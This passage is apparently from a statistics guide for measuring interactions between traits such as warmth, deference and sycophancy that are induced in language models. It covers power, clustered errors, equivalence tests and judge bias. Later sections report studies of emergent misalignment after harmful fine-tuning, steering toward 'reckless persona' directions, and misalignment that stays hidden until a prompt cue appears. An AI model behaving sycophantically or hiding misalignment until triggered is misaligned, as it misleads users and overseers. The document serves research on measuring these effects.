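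Even with a finer grid, an apparent effect of combining two particular traits may come only from pushing the activations further. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) addresses this by adding random directions matched in size to the joint intervention. The study steered features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler parts. Sweeping the coefficient in this study revealed abrupt switches in behavior that a test at one strength would miss.

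### Shared saturation or a specific interaction?

As with a ceiling effect, two traits can look sub-additive just because both act through one response that levels off. For example, warmth and deference might both raise sycophancy by making a model more agreeable. The squared terms of the response surface help test this explanation.

Suppose the traits affect the score only through a weighted sum of their strengths, z = ax₁ + bx₂, and the score is a curved function of that sum, y = c₀ + c₁z + c₂z². Multiplying out z² gives:

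β₁₁ = c₂a²

β₂₂ = c₂b²

β₁₂ = 2c₂ab

It follows that β₁₂² = 4β₁₁β₂₂, so the squared terms determine the cross term except for its sign. If the response flattens, c₂ is negative, and β₁₂ is also negative if both traits shift the response in the same direction.

For example, the surface y = 50 + 12x₁ + 12x₂ − 3(x₁ + x₂)² has an interaction contrast of −24 between its corners. But the squared terms both have coefficient −3 and the cross term has coefficient −6, so 6² = 4 × 3 × 3. The shared response accounts for the whole interaction, and there is no sign of an effect specific to this pair of traits.

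If saturation alone curved the earlier worked surface, the squared coefficients of −6 and −4 would require a cross coefficient of about −9.8. Because both traits raise the score at the center, they would be sub-additive there. The actual cross coefficient is +4, so something about the combination makes each trait more effective.

Pharmacologists use a similar check when they test two drugs together. They ask what would happen if both were the same drug. Suppose a steering vector raises a score from 20 to 40 at a coefficient of 1 and to 50 at a coefficient of 2. Adding the vector twice at a coefficient of 1 is the same as using it once at 2, so the result is 50. The additive prediction is 60, so the vector appears to interact with itself by −10. If a different vector also raises the score to 40 alone, and the two together raise it to 50, their combined effect is the same as that of doubling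 the first vector's coefficient.

Pharmacologists use this idea in a definition called Loewe additivity, under which a drug is always additive with itself. Let d₁ and d₂ be the doses in a combination, and D₁ and D₂ the doses of each drug that would produce the same effect alone. The combination is additive if d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂ = 1. By this definition, two different vectors that together reach 60 in the example are synergistic, although their interaction contrast is zero. Researchers can use the contrast to check whether adding the separate effects predicts the joint score, and Loewe additivity to check whether mixing two traits differs from using more of one. The same check works for a LoRA adapter, whose strength researchers can double, but repeating a persona prompt doesn't reliably double its dose.

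Testing whether β₁₂² = 4β₁₁β₂₂ assumes that each strength contributes proportionally to the shared response. If one vector has diminishing effects of its own before the two combine, the equation can fail without any specific interaction. The sign of β₁₂ is more reliable, because saturation alone can't make two traits that both raise a score super-additive. Researchers also need a margin of error for the difference between the two sides of the equation, since squared terms are often the least precise part of the fit.

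### Coherence as a second outcome

The highest point on a trait surface is of little use if the model's output there is incoherent. Studies that steer one trait handle this in two ways. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) picks the settings with the highest trait scores among those that keep at least 90% of baseline coherence. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering methods at equal coherence. It searches for the coefficient that gives a target coherence by repeatedly halving the range between 0 and 10, then interpolates the trait score at that point. The search relies on coherence falling steadily as the coefficient rises.

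With two traits, many pairs of strengths give the same coherence, so researchers need a surface for coherence too. Box suggests laying the contour lines of one outcome over those of another. Suppose the coherence of the model in the worked example is 80 − 10x₁ − 5x₂, and the researchers require at least 75. The trait peak at (0.8, 0.9) has a coherence of 67.5, which is too low. Settings meet the requirement when 2x₁ + x₂ is at most 1. Among them, (0.3, 0.4) has the highest trait score, 52.7. That score is 1.5 points below the peak, and both steering coefficients are lower by about half a unit.

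In this example, coherence is 75 with only trait 1 at full strength and 85 with only trait 2 at full strength, so both pass. With both at full strength it is 65, which fails, even though their effects on coherence add exactly. Each vector's safe range therefore has to be measured again when the vectors are combined. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) applied two vectors at once in two models and found that many responses scored below 75% for coherence. Trait expression also fell by at least 15% under every method of combining the vectors.

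### Shares of a training mixture

When the factors are shares of a training set, researchers cannot change one while holding all the others fixed, as an ordinary response surface requires. If a set contains only warm and deferential examples, raising the warm share from 50% to 60% lowers the deferential share to 40%. Because the shares always sum to one, an ordinary second-order model has redundant terms and no unique set of coefficients.

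The statistician Henry Scheffé's mixture models solve this by dropping the constant and the squared terms. For two kinds of data with shares x₁ and x₂, the model is:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂

Here β₁ and β₂ are the scores after training on only one kind of data, and β₁₂ measures how far a blend departs from the straight line between those two scores. Suppose sycophancy is 40 after training on only warm examples, 50 after only deferential examples, and 60 after an equal blend. The straight line gives 45 for the blend, so the excess is 15. This equals β₁₂ × 0.5 × 0.5, so β₁₂ is 60.

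This β₁₂ is not an interaction contrast. Suppose the model scored 20 before training, and half a training set of either kind produces 80% of the effect of a full one. The warm half then adds 16 points and the deferential half adds 24, bringing the score to 60. The effects are additive, and the blend scores above the straight line only because each kind of data has diminishing returns.

Researchers can test for an interaction by adding a third, neutral kind of data that should affect neither trait. For example, each training set could have either 0% or 30% warm examples and either 0% or 30% deferential examples, with neutral examples making up the rest. This gives a two-by-two experiment with training sets of equal size. The baseline is a model trained only on neutral data, and each effect is the result of replacing neutral examples with trait examples.

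## How many prompts, samples and training runs does an interaction need?

After choosing the cells of an experiment, researchers must decide how much data to collect in each. Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting a main effect of the same size, because an interaction contrast combines the errors of four cell averages.

### The error in an interaction contrast

Suppose every cell of a two-by-two experiment has n independent outputs, and the scores within a cell have a standard deviation of σ. The average of one cell then has a variance of σ²/n. Variances add whether we add the averages or subtract them, which gives three standard errors:

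- The interaction contrast uses all four averages at full weight. Its variance is 4σ²/n and its standard error is 2σ/√n.
- A main effect is the mean of two simple effects, so each average gets a weight of one half. Its standard error is σ/√n.
- A simple effect is the difference between two averages, so its standard error is √2 × σ/√n.

With σ = 30 and 100 outputs per cell, these standard errors are 6, 3 and 4.2 points.

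Power is the probability that a test detects a true effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which requires a true effect about 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the other 0.84 ensures that four estimates in five get there. The number of outputs per cell needed to detect a contrast of δ is therefore:

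n = (2.8 × 2σ / δ)² = (5.6σ / δ)²

Detecting a 10-point interaction when σ = 30 requires n = 16.8², or about 282 outputs per cell and 1,130 in total. A 5-point interaction requires four times as many.

When the outcome is a rate, the variance of a single response is p(1 − p). Suppose a behavior occurs in 5% of responses at baseline, 20% with either trait and 45% with both, 10 points more than the additive prediction. The four variances sum to 0.615, so each cell needs n = 2.8² × 0.615 / 0.10², or about 480 responses. In the earlier example with a joint rate of 54%, the variances were almost the same but the contrast was 19 points, so each cell would need only about 134 responses.

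These figures apply to interactions measured in percentage points. In log odds, the variance of a cell's estimate is roughly 1/(np(1 − p)), which is largest for rare behaviors. The 5% baseline then contributes more than half of the contrast's variance, so researchers using log odds should collect extra responses at baseline.

### The factor of 16

The statistician Andrew Gelman's much-quoted blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* compares interactions with main effects. The interaction's standard error is twice as large, so detecting an interaction the size of the main effect takes four times as much data. Gelman also assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect, which multiplies the requirement by four again.

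The second assumption depends on the case, as Gelman's follow-up post shows with examples like these:

| Effect of A without B | Effect of A with B | Main effect of A | Interaction contrast | Data needed, compared with the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | The same |

In the first case, an experiment with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for the interaction. If the interaction is significant, its estimate will on average be more than three times too large, because only exaggerated estimates reach significance.

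MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a guide from a brain research unit in Cambridge, disputes the general rule. It simulates experiments with 40 participants in four equal groups, using the same coefficient for each factor and for their product, and finds a power of about 35% for all three. The simulation standardizes the factors, which in a balanced experiment amounts to −1/+1 coding. Each coefficient is then a sum of the four cell averages, with different signs, divided by four, so all the coefficients have the same standard error, σ/(2√n).

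Both calculations are correct, but they define "equal size" differently. As shown earlier, with −1/+1 coding a main effect is twice its coefficient and the interaction contrast is four times its coefficient. When the coefficients are equal, the contrast is therefore twice as large as the main effect. This is the case in the last row of the table, and Gelman also finds that the two effects then need the same amount of data.

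Planning around four expected cell scores is therefore safer than planning around a standardized "interaction effect size". The scores also make it easy to compare the interaction contrast with the effect of one trait alone, which is often more relevant than that trait's main effect. Simonsohn (2014), on the blog Data Colada, calculates that a study needs at least twice as many participants per cell to show that a second factor removes an effect as it needs to show the effect itself. If the second factor reduces the effect by only 70%, the study needs four times as many.

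### Sample size and the shape of the interaction

*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* (Sommet et al., 2023) calculates sample sizes for interactions of different shapes, using effects typical of psychology. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) summarizes the results for 80% power. The last column below follows from the formula for n.

| What trait B does to the effect of trait A | Total sample | Per cell | Contrast, in standard deviations |
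|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses it | 256 | 64 | 0.70 |
| Removes it | 1,024 | 256 | 0.35 |
| Reduces it by somewhat less than half | 5,575 | 1,394 | 0.15 |

Prompts and steering vectors can move trait scores much further than a typical psychology experiment moves its participants, so these totals are not targets for language models. But if trait A has the same effect alone in each case, a reversal should still be the easiest interaction to detect and a partial reduction the hardest. Unfortunately, we would also expect a partial reduction when two traits push a score toward the same ceiling.

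Psychologists have often used samples that were too small to detect interactions reliably. Sommet and colleagues found that 159 recent studies had a median power of 18% for interactions of typical size. Schweizer and Köppel cite an analysis of 131 replication attempts in which 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. They consider low power a likely reason.

Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 100 pairs of traits, of which 20 truly interact. At the 5% level, the other 80 pairs will produce about four false positives. With 80% power, the researchers will find about 16 of the real interactions, so most of their findings will be correct. With 18% power, they will find three or four, and about half of their findings will be false.

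### Running every cell on the same prompts

The calculations so far assume that every output is independent. But researchers often generate several outputs from each test prompt, and outputs from the same prompt form a cluster of similar scores. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error tripled when the calculation accounted for similar scores on questions about the same passage.

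Researchers can use this similarity by running every cell on the same prompts. For each prompt, they calculate one interaction contrast, d, from its scores in the four cells.

If a prompt tends to elicit flattery in every cell, the extra flattery cancels out of d. A prompt that makes the model especially responsive to trait A also leaves d unchanged, because it raises the scores with A only and with both traits by the same amount. The estimated interaction is the average of d over all prompts, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

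In MRC CBU's simulation, measuring the same participants in all four cells, with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, raised power from about 35% to 60%. The gain was the same for the interaction and the main effects. Using the same prompts in every cell may help even more with language models, because the cells are versions of one model.

### More prompts or more samples per prompt?

Let m be the number of prompts and k the number of outputs per prompt in each cell. The variance of the estimated interaction is:

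(τ² + 4σ_w² / k) / m

Here σ_w is the standard deviation among outputs from the same prompt in the same cell, and τ is the standard deviation of the true interaction across prompts. Increasing k shrinks only the sampling term, 4σ_w²/k, so further samples make little difference once that term is well below τ².

Suppose both σ_w and τ are 20 points. These are the requirements for detecting a 10-point interaction:

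| Outputs per prompt in each cell | Prompts | Total outputs per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157 | 157 |
| 2 | 94 | 188 |
| 4 | 63 | 252 |
| 10 | 44 | 440 |
| 50 | 34 | 1,700 |

Even with unlimited samples per prompt, the experiment would need about 31 prompts. For a fixed number of outputs, using as many different prompts as possible is always best. Sampling the same prompt repeatedly is worthwhile when good prompts are scarce or take a long time to write.

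Treating repeated samples from the same prompt as independent can produce many false positives. Suppose researchers use 20 prompts with 50 outputs each, and the overall standard deviation of scores in a cell is 30. If they count 1,000 independent outputs per cell, they will calculate a standard error of 1.9 points for the interaction, when the true figure is about 4.6. They will then find a significant interaction about 42% of the time even if the traits do not interact on average. The experiment by Hahm and colleagues described earlier raises the same concern, because its 100 answers per behavior came from only ten questions.

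Recent studies seem to disagree about the value of repeated samples. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that random variation between answers to the same question usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On a test of 164 coding problems, two models with scores around 50% would have to differ by about 11 points for a significant result without pairing their answers by question. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and averaging many answers per question reduced it to between 2 and 4. But *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that asking each question three times was inefficient, with 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan with the same budget that put new questions first.

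Messing and Wang probably differ because they measured different things. Messing estimated average scores, which depend heavily on whether the sample includes hard questions. Wang estimated differences between models. Much of the variation in difficulty cancels in a difference, so sampling noise is a larger share of what remains. An interaction contrast is also a difference, so repeated samples should help it more than they help an average score, up to the limit set by τ.

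Some measures, such as the log odds between two fixed answers, have no sampling noise because researchers can calculate them directly from the model's probabilities without generating text. For written responses, Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the outputs are) to reduce noise, because this changes the behavior under study and can increase the variation between questions. In one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the smallest variance that repeated sampling could achieve.

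### Clustered errors, bootstraps and mixed models

With the same prompts in every cell, the simplest analysis is a t-test on the per-prompt contrasts. If the prompts come in groups, researchers should average the contrasts within each group first. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote 30 questions about a model's self-interest, had another model paraphrase each one six ways, and counted the resulting 180 prompts as 30 independent units.

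Kaplan calculated confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For an interaction, researchers would draw prompts at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's four cells together, and recalculate the contrast. The middle 95% of the results from 10,000 repetitions is the confidence interval. If some prompts are paraphrases of the same question, researchers should resample whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of each one together.

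With 30 questions, Kaplan could detect a shift of about 3 points between two versions of a model that gave the desired answer around 95% of the time. For models that did so 63% to 85% of the time, the smallest detectable shift was 6.5 to 11 points. An interaction involves four conditions instead of two, so with similar noise the smallest detectable interaction would be about 1.4 times as large, or 9 to 15 points for those models.

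A mixed model is a regression that also estimates how much the results vary between prompts. It is useful when some cells are missing prompts or have unequal numbers of outputs. In the R software package lme4, a suitable formula is:

score ~ A*B + (A*B | prompt)

The part in parentheses lets the baseline, the effect of each trait and the interaction all vary from prompt to prompt. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) used a simpler formula that lets only the overall score vary by question. In a comparison of six models on 1,497 questions, leaving out the term for question raised the standard error of a difference from 1.30 to 1.57 percentage points, because the analysis lost the benefit of pairing.

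The simpler formula worked there because each model answered each question once. With many outputs per prompt, it treats differences in the interaction from prompt to prompt as independent noise in each output. In the example with 20 prompts and 50 outputs each, it would give a standard error of about 1.4 points instead of 4.6. Researchers can avoid this underestimate by averaging the outputs for each prompt in each cell before fitting the statistical model.

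Mixed models can also fail without an obvious error. Mandujano Reyes describes a "singular fit", in which the software estimated no variation between clusters and therefore ran an ordinary regression. Researchers who get a singular-fit warning should check the result against the per-prompt contrasts.

All these methods are less reliable in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that error bars based on a normal distribution are usually far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred data points. A t-test partly corrects for this, but not when a behavior is very rare. If none of 100 independent responses shows the behavior, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, although the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

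The judge is another source of error. In a safety benchmark scored by three judges, Messing found that the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements over particular responses for another 17%. A contrast should be less affected if the same judge scores every cell, because a judge that is equally lenient everywhere shifts all four scores by the same amount. A judge that makes errors only when the traits are combined would still bias the result, and more data would not help. Having a second judge score some of the responses is more informative than repeating the first judge's scoring, which may change very little. Kaplan's judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 responses twice.

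### Counting training runs

Suppose researchers fine-tune one model for each of four cells and collect 10,000 outputs from each model. They will know those four models' scores very precisely, but training again with a different seed would produce models with somewhat different scores. For a claim about the effect of the training, the sample size is one training run per cell, so the experiment can't distinguish an interaction from variation between runs.

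With r runs per cell, the standard error of the interaction contrast is 2σ_run/√r, where σ_run is the standard deviation of the score between runs. With three runs per cell, the smallest detectable interaction is about 3.2 times σ_run if researchers already know σ_run. If they have to estimate it from the same 12 runs, this rises to 3.7 times:

| Training runs per cell | Total runs | Smallest detectable interaction |
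|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 5.3 × σ_run |
| 3 | 12 | 3.7 × σ_run |
| 5 | 20 | 2.7 × σ_run |
| 10 | 40 | 1.8 × σ_run |

If sycophancy scores vary by 4 points from run to run, an experiment with three runs per cell can reliably detect only interactions of about 15 points or more.

Kaplan repeated a few fine-tunes with new seeds. Models trained entirely on harmful medical advice gave the desired answer less often than models trained on correct advice, by 12.1 points in one run and 12.4 in the other. The close agreement is encouraging, but two runs are too few to estimate σ_run well. If run scores follow a normal distribution, the true σ_run could plausibly be anywhere from half to 30 times the estimate. Pooling repeats from every cell gives a much better estimate. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* did this to get its run-to-run figure of 0.0036 nats.

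An experiment can use fewer training runs when only one trait requires training. Researchers can train several models with trait A and several without it, then test each one with and without a prompt for trait B. If one run happens to produce a generally sycophantic model, its score rises both with and without the prompt, so the increase cancels out of the measured effect of the prompt. The interaction is the average effect of the prompt in models with trait A minus its average effect in the others. MRC CBU's simulation confirms that an interaction gains this advantage even if only one of the two factors varies within each participant.

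Researchers can also use the same seeds in every cell and calculate one contrast per seed, as they would with prompts. But with three seeds, the contrast has to exceed 4.3 standard errors to be significant, compared with 2.3 in the unpaired analysis of 12 runs, so sharing seeds is worthwhile only if it makes scores from the same seed much more similar. Three adapters for trait A and three for trait B can make nine combinations, but these are not independent runs, because each adapter appears in three of them.

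### Supporting additivity with an equivalence test

A non-significant interaction doesn't show that the effects are additive. With 100 independent outputs per cell and a standard deviation of 30, an experiment would miss a true 10-point interaction about 60% of the time.

Simonsohn cites a famous psychology paper in which people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth than between their lips. A second experiment tested whether the effect was smaller when participants held the pen only after seeing the cartoons. By Simonsohn's rule, it needed at least twice the original 31 participants per cell, but it had 21. The interaction was not significant, and the researchers took this as support for their theory.

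Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether the interaction is small enough to ignore. Before the experiment, they choose a margin, such as 10 points in either direction. Afterward, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the contrast. If the whole interval lies within the margin, they can conclude that the effects are additive to within 10 points. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

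Suppose the estimated contrast is 4 points. With a standard error of 6, the 90% interval runs from −6 to 14, so the result is inconclusive. With a standard error of 3, it runs from −1 to 9, which supports additivity within the margin. An interaction can also be both significant and small enough to ignore, as when the estimate is 7 points with a standard error of 1.5 and the interval runs from 4.5 to 9.5.

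If the true interaction is zero, an equivalence test with a 10-point margin and 80% power needs about 308 independent outputs per cell at σ = 30, slightly more than are needed to detect a 10-point interaction. If the true interaction is 3 points, the test needs about 450 per cell. Halving the margin when the true interaction is zero quadruples the number of outputs needed.

The margin should reflect how large an error in the additive prediction must be to change a decision. Researchers must set it in advance, because otherwise they could widen it until the result fits. Kaplan reports the smallest margin that each result supports, so readers can judge whether it is narrow enough, and compares it with a margin of 5 points. Kaplan used the 5-point margin in planning but acknowledges not formally fixing it before taking the measurements.

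Such a conclusion applies only to the conditions tested. Kaplan tested a model that can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, the model gave the desired answer 1.2 points less often after fine-tuning on medical advice that was 75% harmful than after training on correct advice, with a 95% interval from 3.2 points less to 1.4 points more. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. The interaction between fine-tuning and reasoning was therefore about 29 points, and testing only with reasoning on would have missed it.

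### A simulation recipe

The formulas give a starting point, but they ignore ceilings, unequal variances and missing data. Simulation can handle all of these. MRC CBU and *The ‘No-Way’ Interactions* provide R code for simple two-by-two experiments, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) can estimate power by simulation for comparisons of two models. For an experiment on traits, researchers can proceed as follows:

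1. **Set the target.** Choose the outcome, the scale, the smallest interaction worth detecting and the margin for an equivalence test. Write down a plausible score for each of the four cells.
2. **Run a pilot.** Use about 30 prompts in all four cells, with at least five outputs per prompt. Estimate σ_w from the variation among repeated outputs. To estimate τ², take the variance of the per-prompt contrasts and subtract 4σ_w²/k. If the result is negative, try several plausible values instead of assuming that τ is zero. For traits that require training, include repeated runs.
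3. **Generate artificial data.** Give each simulated prompt its own baseline, effect of each trait and interaction, then add variation between outputs. If each cell has its own training runs, give every run a random shift. Limit judge scores to between 0 and 100, or draw yes-or-no outcomes for a rate. Check that the cell averages still give the intended interaction, since the limits can change it.
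4. **Analyze the data exactly as planned.** Record whether the 95% interval excludes zero and whether the 90% interval lies within the margin.
5. **Repeat 2,000 times.** The share of significant results is the power, with a standard error of about one percentage point.
6. **Set the interaction to zero and repeat.** About 5% of the results should be significant. A much higher share means that the analysis is wrong, for example because it treats outputs from the same prompt as independent. The share that passes the equivalence test is the power to support additivity.
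7. **Compare designs.** Vary the numbers of prompts, outputs and training runs, and choose the cheapest combination that reaches 80% power.

Pilot estimates are uncertain, so researchers should repeat the simulation with σ_w, τ and σ_run somewhat larger than the pilot suggests. If the design tests many pairs of traits, step 4 should use the corrected significance threshold. With 45 pairs and a Bonferroni correction, each interaction needs to be about 4.1 standard errors from zero instead of 2.8, which roughly doubles the data needed.

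## What else can look like an interaction between traits?

An interaction contrast can differ from zero because combining the traits also changed something else, such as the length of the prompt or the amount of training data. Such a change creates a false interaction only if its effect on the score when both traits are present differs from the sum of its effects when each trait is present alone. For example, if each added instruction lowers the score by 3 points whatever its content, the four cells lose 0, 3, 3 and 6 points, and the losses cancel out of the contrast.

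### Longer prompts

A prompt for two traits is longer than a prompt for one, and it has to put one trait first. If a model follows the first instruction more closely than the second, the trait that comes second has a weaker effect in the joint cell than in its single-trait cell, where it comes first. The traits then look sub-additive even if they don't interact.

As a control, researchers give every prompt two slots. In a cell with one trait, the other slot holds a neutral sentence of the same length, and in the baseline both slots hold neutral sentences. Researchers then randomize the order of the slots in every cell.

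Seemingly neutral text can affect a fine-tuned model. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* trained models to show pairs of traits, such as writing in French and being playful. When every training example contained the same irrelevant sentence, the models showed some traits weakly or not at all in tests without it. In another setup, irrelevant sentences made the traits generalize better. A trait prompt could therefore weaken a trained trait just by making the context less like the training data. Researchers who combine fine-tuning with prompts should try several neutral sentences to see whether they also change the trained trait.

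### Larger steering pushes

An apparent interaction between two steering vectors may arise only because adding both pushes the activations further than adding either one alone. Together, two vectors that are each 10 units long push the activations 14.1 units if they are at right angles, and 17.3 units if their cosine similarity is 0.5.

To control for this, researchers can add a random vector wherever a trait vector is missing. Random directions are almost at right angles to any given trait vector because activations have thousands of dimensions. If the two trait vectors are also at right angles to each other, adding a random vector 10 units long to each single-trait condition makes the pushes equal in size. If the trait vectors' cosine similarity is 0.5, that random vector should be 14.1 units long, and the baseline should get a random push of 17.3 units.

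A single random vector might affect the trait by chance, so it is better to average over several. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five, each matched in length to the steering vector. Its main standardized effect ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06 depending on which random vector served as the control. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that pushing activations in "reckless persona" directions raised the share of misaligned responses to as much as 45.4%, while a random push of the same size had almost no effect.

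Another option, tested in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), is to rescale the activations to their original length after steering. But rescaling can itself make traits look sub-additive. Suppose the original activation and both steering vectors are 10 units long and at right angles to one another. After rescaling, each vector contributes 7.1 units when added alone but 5.8 when both are added. Adding the random partners before rescaling solves this, because every cell then shrinks by the same factor.

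### Extra training

Combining two training sets usually doubles the amount of data. Researchers can keep the total fixed by adding neutral examples to the single-trait sets, as described earlier, but they also need to match the variety of the data. If trait A comes from medical questions and trait B from financial ones, the joint set covers both subjects, so each single-trait set should also include questions on the other subject, with harmless answers. Nadaf's bad-advice experiment, covered later, used a harmless mixture and merged adapters as controls of this kind.

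Fine-tuning can also shift a trait that is unrelated to the training examples. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual data. Afterwards, 5.88% of coherent responses were misaligned when the data expressed unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% when it was scatological.

The general effect of training produces a false interaction if the baseline is the untrained model. Suppose any training run adds 5 points to a score, and each trait's data adds another 10. An untrained model scores 20, models trained on one trait score 35, and a model trained on both in a single run scores 45. The contrast is 45 − 35 − 35 + 20 = −5, because the additive prediction includes the general effect twice and the joint model's score includes it once. A model with a control adapter, trained in the same way on harmless examples, would score 25, and using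 it as the baseline brings the contrast to zero. If researchers merge separately trained adapters instead, every cell should contain two adapters, with a control adapter in place of each missing trait.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) trained eight models on 13 harmful datasets and on a control for each one. Twelve of the controls paired the harmful dataset's prompts with good answers, and the other, secure code, used different prompts. The average shift toward misaligned behavior was 0.233 for the harmful datasets and −0.023 for the controls (0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible rate). However, one model shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, so researchers can't assume that a control has no effect.

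### A judge that mixes traits

A judge's score for one trait can depend on another trait in the text. Researchers who study human raters call this the halo effect. Suppose warmth has no effect on sycophancy, and deference raises it from 20 to 50 with or without warmth. If the judge scores warm responses 20% too high for sycophancy, the measured scores are 20 at baseline, 24 with warmth, 50 with deference and 60 with both. The contrast is 6, though the true contrast is zero. A judge that added a fixed 4 points to every warm response would create false spillover but no false interaction.

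Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in 12 judges that graded student essays on several criteria. Halo was the correlation between a judge's scores on different criteria after accounting for the essay's overall quality. In a test with six of the judges, scoring each criterion in a separate call cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the judges had more halo than trained human raters. Halo also depends on the task. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges separated four criteria for summaries about as sharply as experts did.

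Judges should therefore score one trait per call, without seeing the trait prompts. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that a label stating a text's source shifted scores on every quality dimension, whatever the actual source.

As a further test, researchers can add a second judge from a different model family and calculate the contrast separately for each judge. Domingues and colleagues calculated their shifts this way, and the two judges' averages differed by less than 0.03 for every model. But judges can agree and still make the same error. On deception, the judges' agreement with human labels was only 0.44 and 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though these figures are based on few responses.

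Human raters should see a random sample from all four cells without knowing which cell each response came from. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) checked a judge this way on 320 responses. In one comparison, humans marked 26.3% of responses as misaligned in one condition and 1.3% in the other, while the judge marked 26.3% and 0%. But 320 ratings would be too few to estimate most interactions from human ratings alone, because with 80 per cell and rates near 25%, the interaction estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

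Human labels are more useful for estimating the judge's error rates. Let q₁ be the share of misaligned responses that the judge catches (its sensitivity) and q₀ the share of acceptable responses that it passes (its specificity). If the true rate is θ, the judge reports:

p = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses estimates of q₁ and q₀ to recover the true rate. If q₁ and q₀ are the same in every cell, the last term cancels out of the contrast, and the judge's errors only shrink any interaction. With the values from *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, 0.851 and 0.989, the measured contrast would be 84% of the true one.

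Judge errors are more serious when they vary between cells. Suppose the true misalignment rates are additive, at 10%, 30%, 30% and 50%, and the judge never flags an acceptable response. If it catches 85% of misaligned responses in the first three cells but 95% in the joint cell, the measured rates are 8.5%, 25.5%, 25.5% and 47.5%, which creates a false interaction of 5 percentage points. Researchers therefore need human labels from every cell, especially the joint one.

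### Counting only coherent responses

Many studies count a behavior only among coherent responses, but inducing a trait can change which responses are coherent. In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, the share of coherent responses fell after fine-tuning in all eight models, by an average of 26.5 percentage points in the worst case.

This filter can produce an interaction by itself. Suppose researchers generate 100 responses per cell:

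| | Coherent | Coherent and misaligned | Rate among coherent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | 100 | 10 | 10.0% |
| Trait A | 70 | 10 | 14.3% |
| Trait B | 70 | 10 | 14.3% |
| Both traits | 40 | 10 | 25.0% |

Neither trait adds any misaligned responses, and their effects on coherence are exactly additive, but the interaction contrast is still 25.0 − 14.3 − 14.3 + 10.0 = 6.4 points. The traits make only aligned responses incoherent, perhaps because long, careful answers become incoherent more easily than short, reckless ones. The interaction remains on the log-odds scale.

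Dividing by all 100 responses gives 10% in every cell, which is correct here, but that method can fail too. Suppose the true misalignment rates are 10%, 20%, 20% and 30%, and the traits garble responses at random, leaving the same numbers coherent as before. The rates among coherent responses are then correct and additive, but the shares of all responses are 10%, 14%, 14% and 12%, which give a contrast of −6. Dividing by all responses is better suited to measuring how often users will receive a coherent, misaligned answer.

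Researchers should therefore report the coherent share in each cell and both versions of the contrast. They can also calculate lower and upper limits for the contrast by counting the excluded responses as aligned or misaligned, first in the way that makes it smallest and then in the way that makes it largest. Domingues and colleagues recalculated their results using only the test items they could score both before and after fine-tuning, and the new results correlated at 1.00 with the originals. This check deals with the loss of whole items, but not with selection among several responses to the same item.

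It is better to avoid the problem by using trait strengths that keep nearly all responses coherent. Another option is to measure the model's preference between fixed answers, as Nadaf did for most results, because this excludes no responses.

### A worked case: alignment fine-tuning and model identity

A small 2026 experiment shows how much the filter can matter. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) had found that some remedies for emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior after training on narrow harmful data) leave it hidden until a cue appears in the prompt. A researcher trying to reproduce this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also made a control model by fine-tuning the original model on 10,000 conversations meant to be helpful and harmless. The control was more misaligned than the original.

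The researcher traced part of the effect to the system prompt. When the user supplies none, Qwen's software inserts "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." That text was in every training example. The researcher then tested both models with and without the first sentence, using 26 questions and GPT-4o as the judge:

| | Coherent responses | Misaligned, among coherent | Misaligned, among all |
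|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no identity sentence | 650 of 650 | 0% | 0% |
| Original model, identity sentence | 650 of 650 | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned, no identity sentence | 1,257 of 1,300 | 2.08% | 1.85% |
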